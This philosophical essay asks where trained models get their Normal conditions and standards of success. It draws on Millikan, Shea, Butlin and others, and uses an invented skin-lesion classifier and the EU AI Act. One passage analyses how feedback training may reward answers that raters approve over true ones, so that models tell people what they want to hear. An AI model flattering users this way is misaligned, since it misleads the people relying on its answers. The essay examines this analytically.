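# Normal conditions for trained models: does the training distribution fix what counts as success?

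## Proper functions, Normal conditions and trained models

In Ruth Garrett Millikan's philosophy, a thing's proper function is what it is for, and its Normal conditions are the circumstances that explain how earlier things of its kind managed to perform that function. Millikan set out the theory in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* and has applied it to hearts, bee dances, words and beliefs. The theory is meant to explain how a thing can have a purpose that it fails to fulfil. A heart too diseased to pump is still for pumping blood. Nothing in its present state seems to give it that purpose, and Millikan argues that the purpose comes from the history of its kind.

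People talk in the same way about machine-learning models, which are computer programs that get their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. People say that a model is for spotting tumours, that it got an answer wrong, or that it failed because the pictures were nothing like the ones in its training. Each of these remarks assumes some standard of success. If Millikan is right about purposes, that standard has to come with a set of Normal conditions, and it isn't obvious where a model would get them. The training examples, the job its designers had in mind, or the use people later make of the model could supply them, or it may be that nothing does.

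### A definition in two parts

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a short version of her definition, with the warning that the full one takes up two chapters of the book. For an item A to have F as a proper function, one of two conditions must hold (and meeting one of them is nearly enough):

1. A began as a reproduction of earlier items, for instance as a copy, or a copy of a copy. Those items actually performed F, thanks in part to the very properties that A reproduces, and A exists because they performed it.
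2. A began as the product of some earlier device. In its circumstances that device had F as a proper function, and in those circumstances it normally gets F done by producing things like A.

A heart meets the first condition. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and breed, and this is part of the causal history that explains why there are hearts now. Hearts have also always made a noise, but the noise did nothing to keep hearts in existence, so Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, does not count it among their functions. Accounts like hers are called selected-effects theories, which hold that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it.

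The second condition yields derived proper functions, which even new things can have. Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, gives the example of a duckling that imprints on its mother. Ducklings inherit a mechanism whose function is to fix in memory the look of their mother, whichever duck that is. In a duckling whose mother is called Sabatha, the mechanism produces a memory whose function is to help the duckling recognise Sabatha. Perhaps nothing has had that function before. The memory derives it from the mechanism, much as a tool can derive a function from its maker's intention.

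### The beaver's splash

We can know that earlier items performed F without knowing how. Millikan calls an account of how they did it a Normal explanation, and one of her standard examples is the beaver.

When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. In Millikan's theory, every signal has a producer and a consumer. Here the signal is the splash, the producer is the beaver that splashes, and the consumers are the beavers that dive. Evolution has fitted producer and consumers to each other, since splashing would be useless if no beavers dived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a procedure for working out what the splash has to correspond to.

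The past occasions that matter are those on which ancestors of today's beavers dived at a splash and gained by it, because those gains explain why beavers still dive at splashes. We then need to identify what else was true on those occasions that accounts for the gain. Presumably, a splash at a certain place and time coincided with danger there and then, and the divers escaped and some lived to have young. Without danger, a dive only wastes energy.

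That account is a Normal explanation. It describes how the divers' response performed its function on the occasions that kept the response in existence. The presence of danger where and when the tail hits the water is a Normal condition because the explanation has to include it. Beavers may well have dived at many false alarms, but those dives are not part of the explanation.

Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, a reply to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, uses honeybees to distinguish success by a fluke from success in the Normal way. Honeybee dances map the position of nectar for the other workers. Suppose there is no nectar where a dance indicates, but the bees find some because a strong wind blows them onto another patch, or because someone traps them at the indicated place and carries them to a good site. They have found nectar, but not in the way that explains why there are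 bee dances. Millikan argues that this would be true even if a few ancestral bees had fed by such luck, because the explanation has to cover the bulk of past successes in the same way, and it starts from nectar being where the dance maps it.

The success of a bee dance depends on many Normal conditions, and nectar in the right place is only one of them. The weather must also be moderate, the air clean enough, the sun not in eclipse and the route free of bee-eaters. Millikan distinguishes these other conditions from what the dance is about. The dancer can vary the dance with the position of the nectar, and the other bees can use that variation, but bees don't dance differently for an eclipse. A condition can therefore be necessary for success without being part of the message.

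### Normal is not the same as usual

Millikan explains in a note that she capitalized the N in "Normal" in 1984 as a reminder that these norms are ideals rather than averages.

Sperm are the clearest example of how a Normal condition can be rare. Very few sperm ever reach an ovum, because there are so few ova. Millikan argues that reaching an ovum is still what a sperm's tail is for, since only the sperm that reached one passed on the makings of further tails. An ovum within reach is therefore a Normal condition for the tail's work, even though most sperm never have one. Rubner (2022), in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*, uses the same case against the idea that a thing's function is whatever it typically does, since sperm typically die without reaching an ovum. Frequency does matter in Millikan's account, but only among the successes. Nearly every sperm that ever contributed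 to reproduction did so by reaching an ovum.

A trait can have a biological function that it rarely performs. Millikan mentions a rumour that human babies go into instant hibernation when they fall into very cold water. Few babies can have owed their lives to this reaction, but it has a biological function if those few were enough to fix the genes responsible. If it never saved anybody and merely came along with something else, it has none. A particular baby may therefore never perform the function, but some babies must once have performed it. Something can also happen all the time without being Normal. Little fish typically get eaten by bigger fish, but Millikan does not count this as biologically normal for little fish.

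Millikan argues that the normal conditions for a mouse are those in which mice's ways of behaving actually helped them survive in the past. She uses a mouse named Amos to reject three definitions that leave out history. If normal conditions were the average conditions for mice, someone could change what is normal for Amos by throwing all the other mice into outer space. If they were the best possible conditions, they would include a world without cats. Defining them as the conditions in which a mouse operates properly would be circular, because operating properly is what needs explaining.

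### Having a function and performing it

An object can do things that aren't its function, and it can fail to perform the function it has. A corkscrew can hold a door open, to borrow Rubner's example, though that isn't what corkscrews are for. A can opener that fails on every can is still a can opener. Millikan thinks purposes differ from mere powers in this respect, since a thing may have a purpose and never achieve it. She objects to theories that start from successful behaviour and are then stretched to cover failures, because they imply that a defective can opener is a borderline can opener, when it is clearly a can opener that works badly.

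A thing can fail to perform its function for two different reasons. A diseased heart cannot pump because something is wrong with the heart, which is a malfunction. A sperm that lands nowhere near an ovum may have nothing wrong with it, but it lacks one of its Normal conditions, so its failure is a mismatch between the sperm and its surroundings. Millikan expects mismatches to be common wherever a function depends on the outside world, since an animal can keep its own insides steady far more easily than its environment.

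### How a model gets its behaviour

A trained model is essentially a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. The formula combines an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, with the weights to produce an output, such as a probability that the photograph shows a cat.

Training a model means finding good weights, which requires a measure of how badly the model is doing, called the loss. For a classifier, a common loss on a single example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1.

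Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. For every weight, the computer works out how the loss on a batch of examples would change if that weight increased slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this for each batch, often many thousands of times. Nobody specifies which features of the examples the model should respond to, so any feature that helps lower the loss can influence the weights.

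Engineers usually train large models in stages. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large and general collection of material. A language model does this by predicting the next fragment of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples suited to a particular job. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. This score is the reward, and it guides training as correct labels do in other methods.

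The training distribution is easily confused with the training history. The distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs, and any labels or rewards, occur in training. For example, one photograph in five might show a malignant growth. The history is the causal process by which performance on particular examples, in a particular order, shaped the model's current weights. Two models can share a distribution and have different histories. Inputs are off-distribution when they differ from those of training in kind or in frequency, such as photographs from a new sort of camera, or familiar photographs from a hospital where the disease is much more common.

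### An invented example

In a made-up example, engineers train a classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. They have 10,000 images from a clinic, 2,000 of malignant lesions and 8,000 of benign ones. Clinic staff tend to lay a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so a ruler appears in 1,900 of the malignant images and 100 of the benign ones.

A program that only detected rulers, and answered "malignant" whenever it found one, would be right about 1,900 malignant lesions and 7,900 benign ones here, or 98% of the 10,000. Suppose gradient descent produces exactly this detector, and the engineers see the 98% and release it for use on photographs from people's phones. If 1,000 of these photographs include 200 of malignant lesions and none with a ruler, the classifier answers "benign" every time. It scores 80% and misses all 200 malignancies. The share of malignant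 lesions is one in five, as at the clinic, so accuracy fell because the new photographs contain no rulers.

Something has plainly gone wrong, but it is unclear which circumstances set the standard that the classifier missed. One could proceed as with the beavers, by collecting the past successes and asking what explains them. The rulers explain nearly all of them, so a ruler beside a malignant lesion may be a Normal condition for this classifier, as danger is for the splash. Or the rulers may have been an accident of the clinic, more like the wind that carries the bees to nectar. The engineers had in mind a deployment with particular users and circumstances, and detecting rulers was no part of the task. The people with the phones have no interest in rulers either, and may never have heard of the clinic. One could also doubt that there is any standard here, and hold that there are only two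 percentages and various people's hopes for the program.

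## The view that training history supplies the conditions

One way to settle the case of the skin-lesion classifier is to treat it as Millikan treats the beaver's splash. On this view, a model's training history explains why it now behaves as it does, whatever counted as success in training sets the standard for that behaviour, and the circumstances that explain those successes are the model's Normal conditions. Most philosophers who hold a view like this came to it by asking whether a model's internal states can represent anything in the world.

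### Success as the outcome that stabilised a behaviour

The view owes a lot to the philosopher Nicholas Shea and his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Scientists often explain an animal's successful behaviour by saying that its brain represented something correctly. For instance, a rat reached the food because its internal map of the maze was accurate. But a rat's movements have many effects, and we need a way to tell which are successes. In a reply to critics, Shea offers the hypothesis that, at least in many central cases, the successes are "task functions". These are roughly the outcomes that an animal or machine can produce in a range of circumstances, and is disposed to produce because of what such outcomes led to before.

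Shea calls the process by which a disposition comes to persist "stabilisation". *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies his account to language models and lists three processes that can stabilise a disposition. Natural selection spreads dispositions that help animals to breed. A tendency to find food helps an individual animal live longer, so the tendency lasts longer too. Learning from feedback strengthens behaviour that has led to good results. In each case, an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it.

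A frog will snap its tongue at any small black thing that flies past. Frogs have kept this disposition because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, so a frog that catches a black pellet has failed, even though someone who only watched the frog might think it had succeeded.

On Shea's view, something that persists because of its effects has a function only if it persists through certain processes, such as learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains that this restriction avoids an old counterexample. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning repairers is not the leak's function. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can reach the same outcome in many different ways. In Millikan's duckling example, the memory of the mother gets its function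 from the mechanism that produced it. Shea lets learning confer a function directly, so we could look at what a model's training reinforced without first asking what the training algorithm was for.

### Functions for weights, goals for reward learners

Butlin extends Shea's account to the weights of a neural network. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. Butlin concludes that once training has stabilised a feature of a system, the feature's function is to do whatever led training to keep it. In the abstract of a talk, Rosa Cao draws a similar parallel between the quantity that training optimises and biological fitness.

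Butlin's main example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After some training, a pattern of activity inside the network may tend to occur when a picture shows a panda. Training then tends to keep weights that turn this pattern into the answer "panda", because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore has the function of classifying images, which it can do well or badly. Butlin denies that AlexNet has a goal, and compares it to a heart, which has a function without being an agent.

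AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback on each input is the correct output. In reinforcement learning the feedback is a reward, and the system's output also affects which input it gets next. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates the total future reward of taking action *a* in state *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). After each action it moves this estimate towards *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new state and *a*′ is the action it rates highest there. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

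Suppose a game where opening a door scores nothing but leads to a room where taking a gem scores 10. Picking up a coin outside the door scores 1, and taking either the gem or the coin ends the game. Every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. When the program first takes the gem, its estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the program already rates the door above the coin.

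The program has learned to open the door because of what becomes possible afterwards. Butlin calls such outputs instrumental and argues that a system has a goal only if its learning is sensitive to instrumental value. AlexNet's learning isn't, since its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole program because the whole program plays the game from start to finish.

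Engineers sometimes stop a model's learning once it performs well enough. Butlin holds that a reinforcement learner is still an agent after this, because its outputs still result from what it learned. The view needs a similar claim that a model keeps the functions it acquired in training after its weights stop changing. Otherwise a model with fixed weights would lose its standard of success when it was deployed.

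Butlin says that a language model with only pre-training has no goals. When it generates text, each word it writes becomes part of its next input. But in training its outputs never affected its inputs, so it cannot have learned to choose one word for the sake of a later one. His criterion is harder to apply after reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is for a complete reply. If each word counts as an output, early words affect later inputs. If the whole reply counts as a single output, the task looks more like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and Butlin denies that systems for solving such problems are generally agents. He mentions language models trained this way but does not say which description he prefers.

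### Probable text and apt answers

When someone asks a language model for the capital of France and it answers "Paris", we can say that it answered the question correctly or that it continued the text with the fragment most likely to come next. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, but they set different standards for success. Williams argues that training history can determine which description applies, and that different stages of training support different descriptions.

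Pre-training scores a model only on how well it predicts the next fragment of text. Probable continuations are often true, at least if the training text is large and good enough. But if the most likely continuation is false, pre-training does nothing to discourage it. Williams concludes that pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations.

Human feedback is different because people choose between answers by what the answers mean. They may look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, so an absurd answer tends to lose "in virtue of" being inappropriate, as Williams puts it. The model then gives apt answers partly because people preferred its earlier apt answers. Williams infers that a model with this further training can have the task of answering aptly and truthfully, which a purely pre-trained model does not have.

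Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion about feedback. In the revised version of their paper, which cites work from 2025, they imagine engineers who use direct preference optimisation. This method raises the probability of the answers that judges prefer and lowers the probability of the ones they reject, without a separate model to predict the judges' choices. The judges in the example care only about which answer is more truthful. Training then favours internal states that carry information about the world, because those states helped to produce the truthful answers. Such a model can still get facts wrong, since having a function doesn't require performing it reliably. (By Butlin's criterion, training on a fixed set of answers in this way would presumably give the model a function without a goal.)

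Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the judges emphasised accuracy. This seems to imply that the standard of success for a single model could vary by subject. Its answers about medicine might succeed by being true, while its answers about subjects the judges never raised might succeed by being probable.

Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about anything, because it isn't the reason models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states that represent things, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs that have no meaning of their own. This seems right, because a small amount of training can change what counts as success without improving performance much. It is less clear whether fine-tuning stabilises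 a disposition that it leaves unchanged. If a model already answered "Paris" and the raters approved, feedback reinforced the disposition, which is enough to stabilise it on Shea's account. It is harder to say that the ratings stabilised a disposition that played no part in any rated answer.

The bigger problem is that raters can be wrong. Williams's reason for denying that pre-training aims at truth is that it doesn't discourage probable falsehoods. Feedback doesn't discourage falsehoods that the raters believe, so by the same reasoning it would stabilise answers that raters approve of, whether or not they are true. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) themselves mention, as an initial reason for scepticism, that training teaches models "to tell people what they want to hear".

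Williams could appeal to the frog here. Frogs also snap at black pellets, but the disposition survived because it caught flies. Similarly, raters may have approved of many answers because they were true. But people also wrote "Paris" in the training text because Paris is the capital of France. In both stages, the facts reach the model through what people believe. A rater at least judges the model's own answer, and often whether it is true, while the author of a training text may have been writing fiction. The difference between the stages therefore looks like one of degree.

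Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model functions that concern the world. They call predicting the next fragment of text the model's proximate function, and think it may have further, ultimate functions that it performs by predicting well. They argue that descriptions far outnumber situations, so a model that keeps track of the situation needs fewer weights than one that memorises the descriptions. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training for prediction can select for tracking the world.

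The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second, smaller network to read the model's internal activity. This network classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activity to change the owner of a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the internal states have the function of tracking the board, because tracking it made the predictions accurate. But Othello has fixed rules and few kinds of object, and they expect training on ordinary text to produce the same result only in limited areas.

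Williams agrees that a pre-trained model might track the world in this way, but he doesn't think it follows that the whole model's task is to get the world right. Suppose the model is continuing text in the voice of someone bad at geography. It might work out the true capital of a country and then choose a wrong one, because the wrong one is the more likely continuation. The internal step succeeds by matching the facts, even though the model as a whole succeeds by giving a false answer.

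This view affects how researchers should score their experiments. Chen and colleagues altered the internal activity of two pre-trained models so that it fitted the true coordinates of cities less well, and the models became worse at naming the country a city is in. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, although neither model had received human feedback. He thinks they should have measured how probable the answers were as text. He also suggests altering how well the activity fits the statistics of words and comparing the effects, since those statistics can differ from the geographic facts. For example, "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

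### The Normal conditions of each stage

None of these philosophers lists the Normal conditions for each stage of training. Goldstein and Levinstein come closest. They say that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. They grant that mutation changes genes at random and that training doesn't change weights that way, but they think the difference is irrelevant. They also say that training gives a clear sense of normal and abnormal pursuit of a goal, but they don't say which circumstances normal pursuit requires. We can work this out by starting from the functions these philosophers propose and asking, as with the beavers, what explains the past successes. The conditions that follow are inferences, and someone who accepted the functions could still dispute them.

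In pre-training, the model succeeded when it gave a high probability to the token that came next. These predictions worked because the passage followed patterns common elsewhere in the training text. So one Normal condition is that the model's input still follows those patterns, whether or not what it says is true. In training, the model continued text from elsewhere, but when it writes at length, it increasingly continues its own words. Its Normal conditions then hold only while its own writing follows the patterns of the training text. The internal states of Othello-GPT that track the board have a further Normal condition, that the moves come from a game somebody played by the rules.

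The skin-lesion classifier learned from the clinic's labels, and its answers matched them because rulers usually lay beside malignant lesions and seldom beside benign ones. On this view, that pairing is a Normal condition, and it is missing from the photographs taken on people's phones. The classifier's function is not to find rulers, just as the function of a frog's tongue is not to catch small black things.

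The Normal conditions for a model trained on human feedback depend on whether the feedback stabilised true answers or approved ones. If the function is to give true answers, the Normal conditions are whatever connected the model's cues with the truth during fine-tuning, including facts that may since have changed, such as which city is a country's capital. The raters explain how the model came to have this function, but the model can perform it without them. If the function is to win approval, a Normal condition is an audience that judges much as the raters did. This version of the view has the odd-sounding implication that a user who knows more than the raters is an abnormal circumstance for the model.

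In reinforcement learning, the environment's responses explain past successes. Opening the door succeeded because the door led to the room with the gem and the gem scored 10. The Normal conditions for opening the door are that it still leads to that room and that the gem is still rewarded.

### Models that behave alike

If a model's history determines what counts as success for it, two models could behave identically and have different standards of success, or one of them could have none. Millikan accepts this for living things. On her view, an exact double of a person that came together by accident would have none of the person's proper functions, because it would have the wrong history. Philosophers call such a double swampman, after a story in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates one.

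Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language-model version. One model goes through the normal stages of training. Engineers then set up a second model with random weights, and by coincidence every weight matches the first model's. Both models would answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say there is no objective basis for calling any of the second model's answers correct or incorrect. They add that even a little fine-tuning would begin to give it functions. In a variant, the second model receives only pre-training and happens to end up with the weights of a model that was also trained with feedback. They say this second model has whatever functions pre-training can give but lacks those that came from feedback.

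One objection is that "Warsaw" is the right answer whichever model gives it, and someone planning a trip to Poland could rely on either. Coelho Mollo and Millière can allow that a reader will find the sentence meaningful and true, since on their view people can give meaning to words that ants happen to trace in the sand. But the accidental model lacks a standard of success that doesn't depend on the reader. The two answers also have different explanations, since the trained model produces "Warsaw" partly because answers like it did well in training, and nothing comparable is true of the accidental model. Butlin accepts the same verdict about swampman. Still, the history makes no difference to what either model will do next, so this standard of success is little help in predicting behaviour.

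The accidental double is also very different from the models people ordinarily use. A downloaded model is a copy of the original's trained weights, and it exists because the original worked, so under Millikan's definition it can inherit the original's functions.

Butlin discusses two models that engineers could easily build. The first learns a game by reinforcement learning. The engineers record what it does in every state of the game, then use supervised learning to train the second to make the same choices. The two play identically, but Butlin holds that only the first is an agent, because its learning was sensitive to which actions led to points later. The second model's learning was sensitive only to whether each choice matched the recording, and points matter to its history only because they help to explain what is in the recording.

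Suppose we test this by replacing the gem behind the door with a trap. Both models open the door and lose. The original has failed to reach its goal, and one of its Normal conditions is missing. But if the mimic's function is to match the recorded choices, it has succeeded, because the player in the recording also opens the door. It is strange to call the same losing move a failure in one model and a success in the other. Butlin's account at least gives a reason for the difference, since the original opens the door because doing so led to the gem, and the mimic opens it because the original did.

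Millikan's definition may not support that verdict on the mimic. If the original had chosen differently, the mimic would have too, and the engineers presumably copied the original because it scored well. That comes close to her first condition, under which a copy has the function of the things it reproduces if their success explains why it exists. The mimic would then have the function of scoring points, even if Butlin is right that it has no goal. He could accept this, since his claim about the mimic concerns agency. But then we couldn't determine a model's function from the loss alone, because the training data have a history as well. The same may be true of pre-training, since people wrote much of the text to tell one another true things.

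## The view that the designer's intended deployment supplies the conditions

A can opener that has never opened a can is still for opening cans, and the obvious explanation is that somebody made it for that. We could treat trained models the same way. A model's purpose would be the job its designers meant it to do, and its Normal conditions would be the circumstances in which they meant it to do it. On this view, the skin-lesion classifier is for recognising malignant lesions in photographs from people's phones, and the clinic's photographs were only a means to that end.

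People do seem to think about artefacts this way. German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007) give the example of someone who stirs coffee with a fountain pen, which is still a pen and still for writing. They report that when experimenters describe an object made for one use but now used for another, adults tend to say it is for the use its maker intended. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, similarly takes it as clear that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it is never used to cut anything. These intuitions don't explain how an intention could give an object a purpose, or which circumstances are normal for that purpose.

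### From the maker's intention to the tool

A can opener can get its function from either half of Millikan's definition. If a factory copies an older can opener because it worked, the copy inherits the older one's function. But someone might design a can opener on a completely new principle, so that it resembles no earlier one. Millikan holds that this is still a can opener, even if it doesn't work, and its function has to come from its maker.

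Her explanation starts from the claim that intentions have proper functions too, and that an intention's function coincides with its content. If I intend to get cans opened, the function of my intention is to get cans opened. People can fulfil such intentions by making tools. The new can opener therefore derives its function from the intention that produced it, which already had the function of getting cans opened. A piece of driftwood that looks just like an oar isn't an oar, because no such intention produced it.

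Shea also allows functions to come from design. In the chapter *Functions for Representation* of his 2018 book, he says that a task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that has either been stabilised or been intended by the system's designer. He includes design because a designed function doesn't need a history of success. For instance, engineers could build a robot that reaches a power source from many starting points and then uses the energy to blow itself up. The robot couldn't learn from this outcome because the explosion would destroy it, but reaching the power source and exploding would still be its task.

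### Plans for use

Neither account so far gives much detail about the circumstances that go with a designed function. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two philosophers of technology, say more about them because they think designers mainly produce use plans. A use plan is a series of actions for reaching a goal, and at least one of the actions involves handling the artefact. In *Developing Plans of Use*, Vermaas and Houkes (2003) give the example of John, who wants to dry his hair with a blow-dryer. The plan is to plug the dryer in, switch it on, move it about while rubbing his hair, switch it off and put it away. To follow the plan rationally, he must believe that it will work, that there is electricity and that he has the necessary skill. The designer must have had matching beliefs about users like John and their surroundings.

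Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, define functions relative to such plans. Someone justifiably ascribes a capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan, if four things are true:

1. They believe that the object has the capacity.
2. They believe that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
3. They can justify both beliefs.
4. They have communicated the plan and vouched for these beliefs to others, or they have received the plan and the designer's assurance.

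This view doesn't require the object, or any earlier object, to have succeeded. The plan's assumptions can supply the normal conditions, as past successes do in Millikan's account of the beaver. The plan for the dryer assumes that the power is on, so if the power is off and John's hair stays wet, the dryer need not be faulty.

The definition also rules out many of a designer's aims as functions. Vermaas and Houkes imagine an engineer who designs a laser-guided saw partly to prove her skill and partly to help her company win customers. Neither aim is a function of the saw, because neither is a goal of the plan she gives its users. Similarly, a company may release a model to raise its share price, but that doesn't make raising the share price the model's function.

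For the skin-lesion classifier, the plan might be for the user to photograph the lesion with a phone, in decent light, and see a doctor if the answer is "malignant". This plan assumes a working camera and a patch of human skin, but not a ruler. If training history supplies the conditions, the classifier lacks one of its Normal conditions whenever rulers stop appearing beside malignant lesions. If the use plan supplies them, the classifier is meant for these phone photographs, and it fails on them even though its Normal conditions are met. A photograph of a dog's skin would fall outside the plan.

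The third requirement causes some trouble because the engineers' evidence was a score of 98% on photographs from the clinic, which is weak support for a claim about phones. If they couldn't justify their beliefs, they weren't entitled to ascribe the function, and it would be odd if careless testing meant that the program couldn't count as failing. Houkes and Vermaas can reply that a socially recognised plan sets the standard for proper use, and that designers sometimes make mistakes, so proper use isn't always effective. A person who follows the instructions and gets a false "benign" has used the classifier properly.

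### Unrepresentative of what?

Anyone who learned about the rulers would say that the clinic's photographs were unrepresentative, and the main argument for this view starts from that complaint. A collection can't be unrepresentative of itself, so the complaint must compare the photographs with something else, most naturally the photographs that the classifier was meant to handle. If so, the training set can't be the standard, because we are judging it against those other photographs.

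Suppose the engineers had a second program that examines the lesions themselves and is right 90% of the time, both at the clinic and on phones. The ruler detector is better if judged on the clinic's photographs, where it is right 98% of the time, but worse if judged on phone photographs, where it is right 80% of the time. The engineers would surely prefer the second program, and would say it had been better all along, even when the ruler detector was scoring higher.

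The same dependence appears in a standard method for correcting unrepresentative data. Engineers can give each training example a weight, so that some count for more in the loss. If the training set contains the wrong proportions of malignant and benign lesions, the weight for an example with label *y* is

*w*(*y*) = *P*<sub>use</sub>(*y*) / *P*<sub>train</sub>(*y*),

where *P*<sub>train</sub>(*y*) is the share of that label in training and *P*<sub>use</sub>(*y*) is its share where people will use the model. At the clinic, 20% of the lesions were malignant. If only 2% of the lesions on phones will be, each malignant example gets a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 and each benign one gets 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. The engineers can count the 20% in their data. They have to get the 2% from somewhere else, and they can't look for it until they have decided where people will use the classifier.

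I don't think this argument is enough by itself, because a defender of training history can accept all of it, including that engineers judge their data by what they want. If a shepherd trains a puppy on ducks and it then ignores sheep, the ducks were a poor choice for the shepherd's aims, but the puppy's habits may still be for managing ducks.

The argument is incomplete without Millikan's account of derived functions. She points out that devices which produce things sometimes work in abnormal conditions, and their products may then have an abnormal structure and be unable to do what they are for. We could regard training as the engineers' device for carrying out their intention, and the skewed photographs as an abnormal condition for that device. The ruler detector would then be a badly formed detector of malignant lesions. This connects the fault in the data to a fault in the model, which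 the complaint about representativeness alone didn't do. The puppy is different because the shepherd didn't make it, and its ability to learn has functions of its own.

### Conditions that designers write down

The European Union's AI Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines that purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is usually the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name.

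Under the Act, the intended purpose is set first and the data are then judged against it. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the text on activeMind.legal, their data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, applies the same test to the labels. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness, and the definition of performance suggests that these are also judged against the intended purpose.

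The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex does not change the definition of intended purpose, the central data requirements or Article 15. It also makes a component's safety function depend on whether the component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which is close to the view in this section. The main change is to the timetable. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A skin-lesion classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Neither set of high-risk duties applies as of October 2026.

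The Act shows how to make an intention definite enough to use. It defines the provider's purpose by the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so nobody has to guess what an engineer had in mind. But the Act is poor evidence about where purposes come from, because a legislature can adopt whatever standard it finds workable.

Makers of automated vehicles similarly specify an "operational design domain", which is SAE International's term for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These can include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. Suppose a company specifies motorways in dry or wet weather, but trains its model only on footage of dry motorways and city streets. The domain then includes wet motorways, which are missing from the training distribution, and excludes city streets, which are in it. If the car drifts out of its lane on a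 wet motorway, the company can't excuse the failure by saying that the model was never trained on wet motorways, because it specified that the system would work there.

### Whose intention?

Different people can intend different uses for the same model. The engineers meant the skin-lesion classifier to help people decide whether to see a doctor. An insurer might buy it to screen applicants, and the applicants might use it to work out which moles to leave out of their photographs. Defenders of the view need to explain why the engineers' intentions, rather than the insurer's or the applicants', set the normal conditions.

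Houkes and Vermaas make functions relative to plans for using an artefact, so one artefact can have several functions. Their example is aspirin, which is a painkiller under a plan of taking an occasional high dose and a blood thinner under a plan of taking a low dose every day. Each plan has its own conditions. Some plans are privileged, usually because they come from designers whom society recognises. Most users depend on these designers. The abstract of *Knowledge of artefact functions* describes knowledge of an artefact's proper function as resting mainly on testimony and a social division of labour.

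The AI Act gives priority to the provider and has a separate category, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for predictable departures from the provider's purpose. Under the amended Article 25, if another company turns a system into a high-risk one, that company can take over the role of provider. (Whether later use can change a model's function by itself is a separate question.)

This deals with the insurer better than with disagreement among the engineers. One engineer may want the classifier to catch every malignancy, while another wants few false alarms. If their published plan doesn't choose between these aims, there may be no answer to whether a particular false alarm is a failure or acceptable. A defender of the view can accept this, since the same would be true of any tool whose makers hadn't decided between competing aims.

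### Models meant for everything

A large language model can draft letters, translate recipes and find errors in code. Its developers can't have had each of these uses in mind. The AI Act itself defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, without mentioning an intended purpose. Houkes and Vermaas see a similar difficulty with mobile phones, which have a place in many definite plans "or none clearly".

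One reply is that an intention can be general. Someone who makes a notebook needn't foresee what people will write in it, and developers could likewise intend a model to give helpful answers to whatever people ask. But such an intention excludes very little. If the developers meant the model for every question in every language, then each bad answer is a failure in the conditions they intended it for. That standard is demanding, though perhaps fair for a company that advertises its model in those terms.

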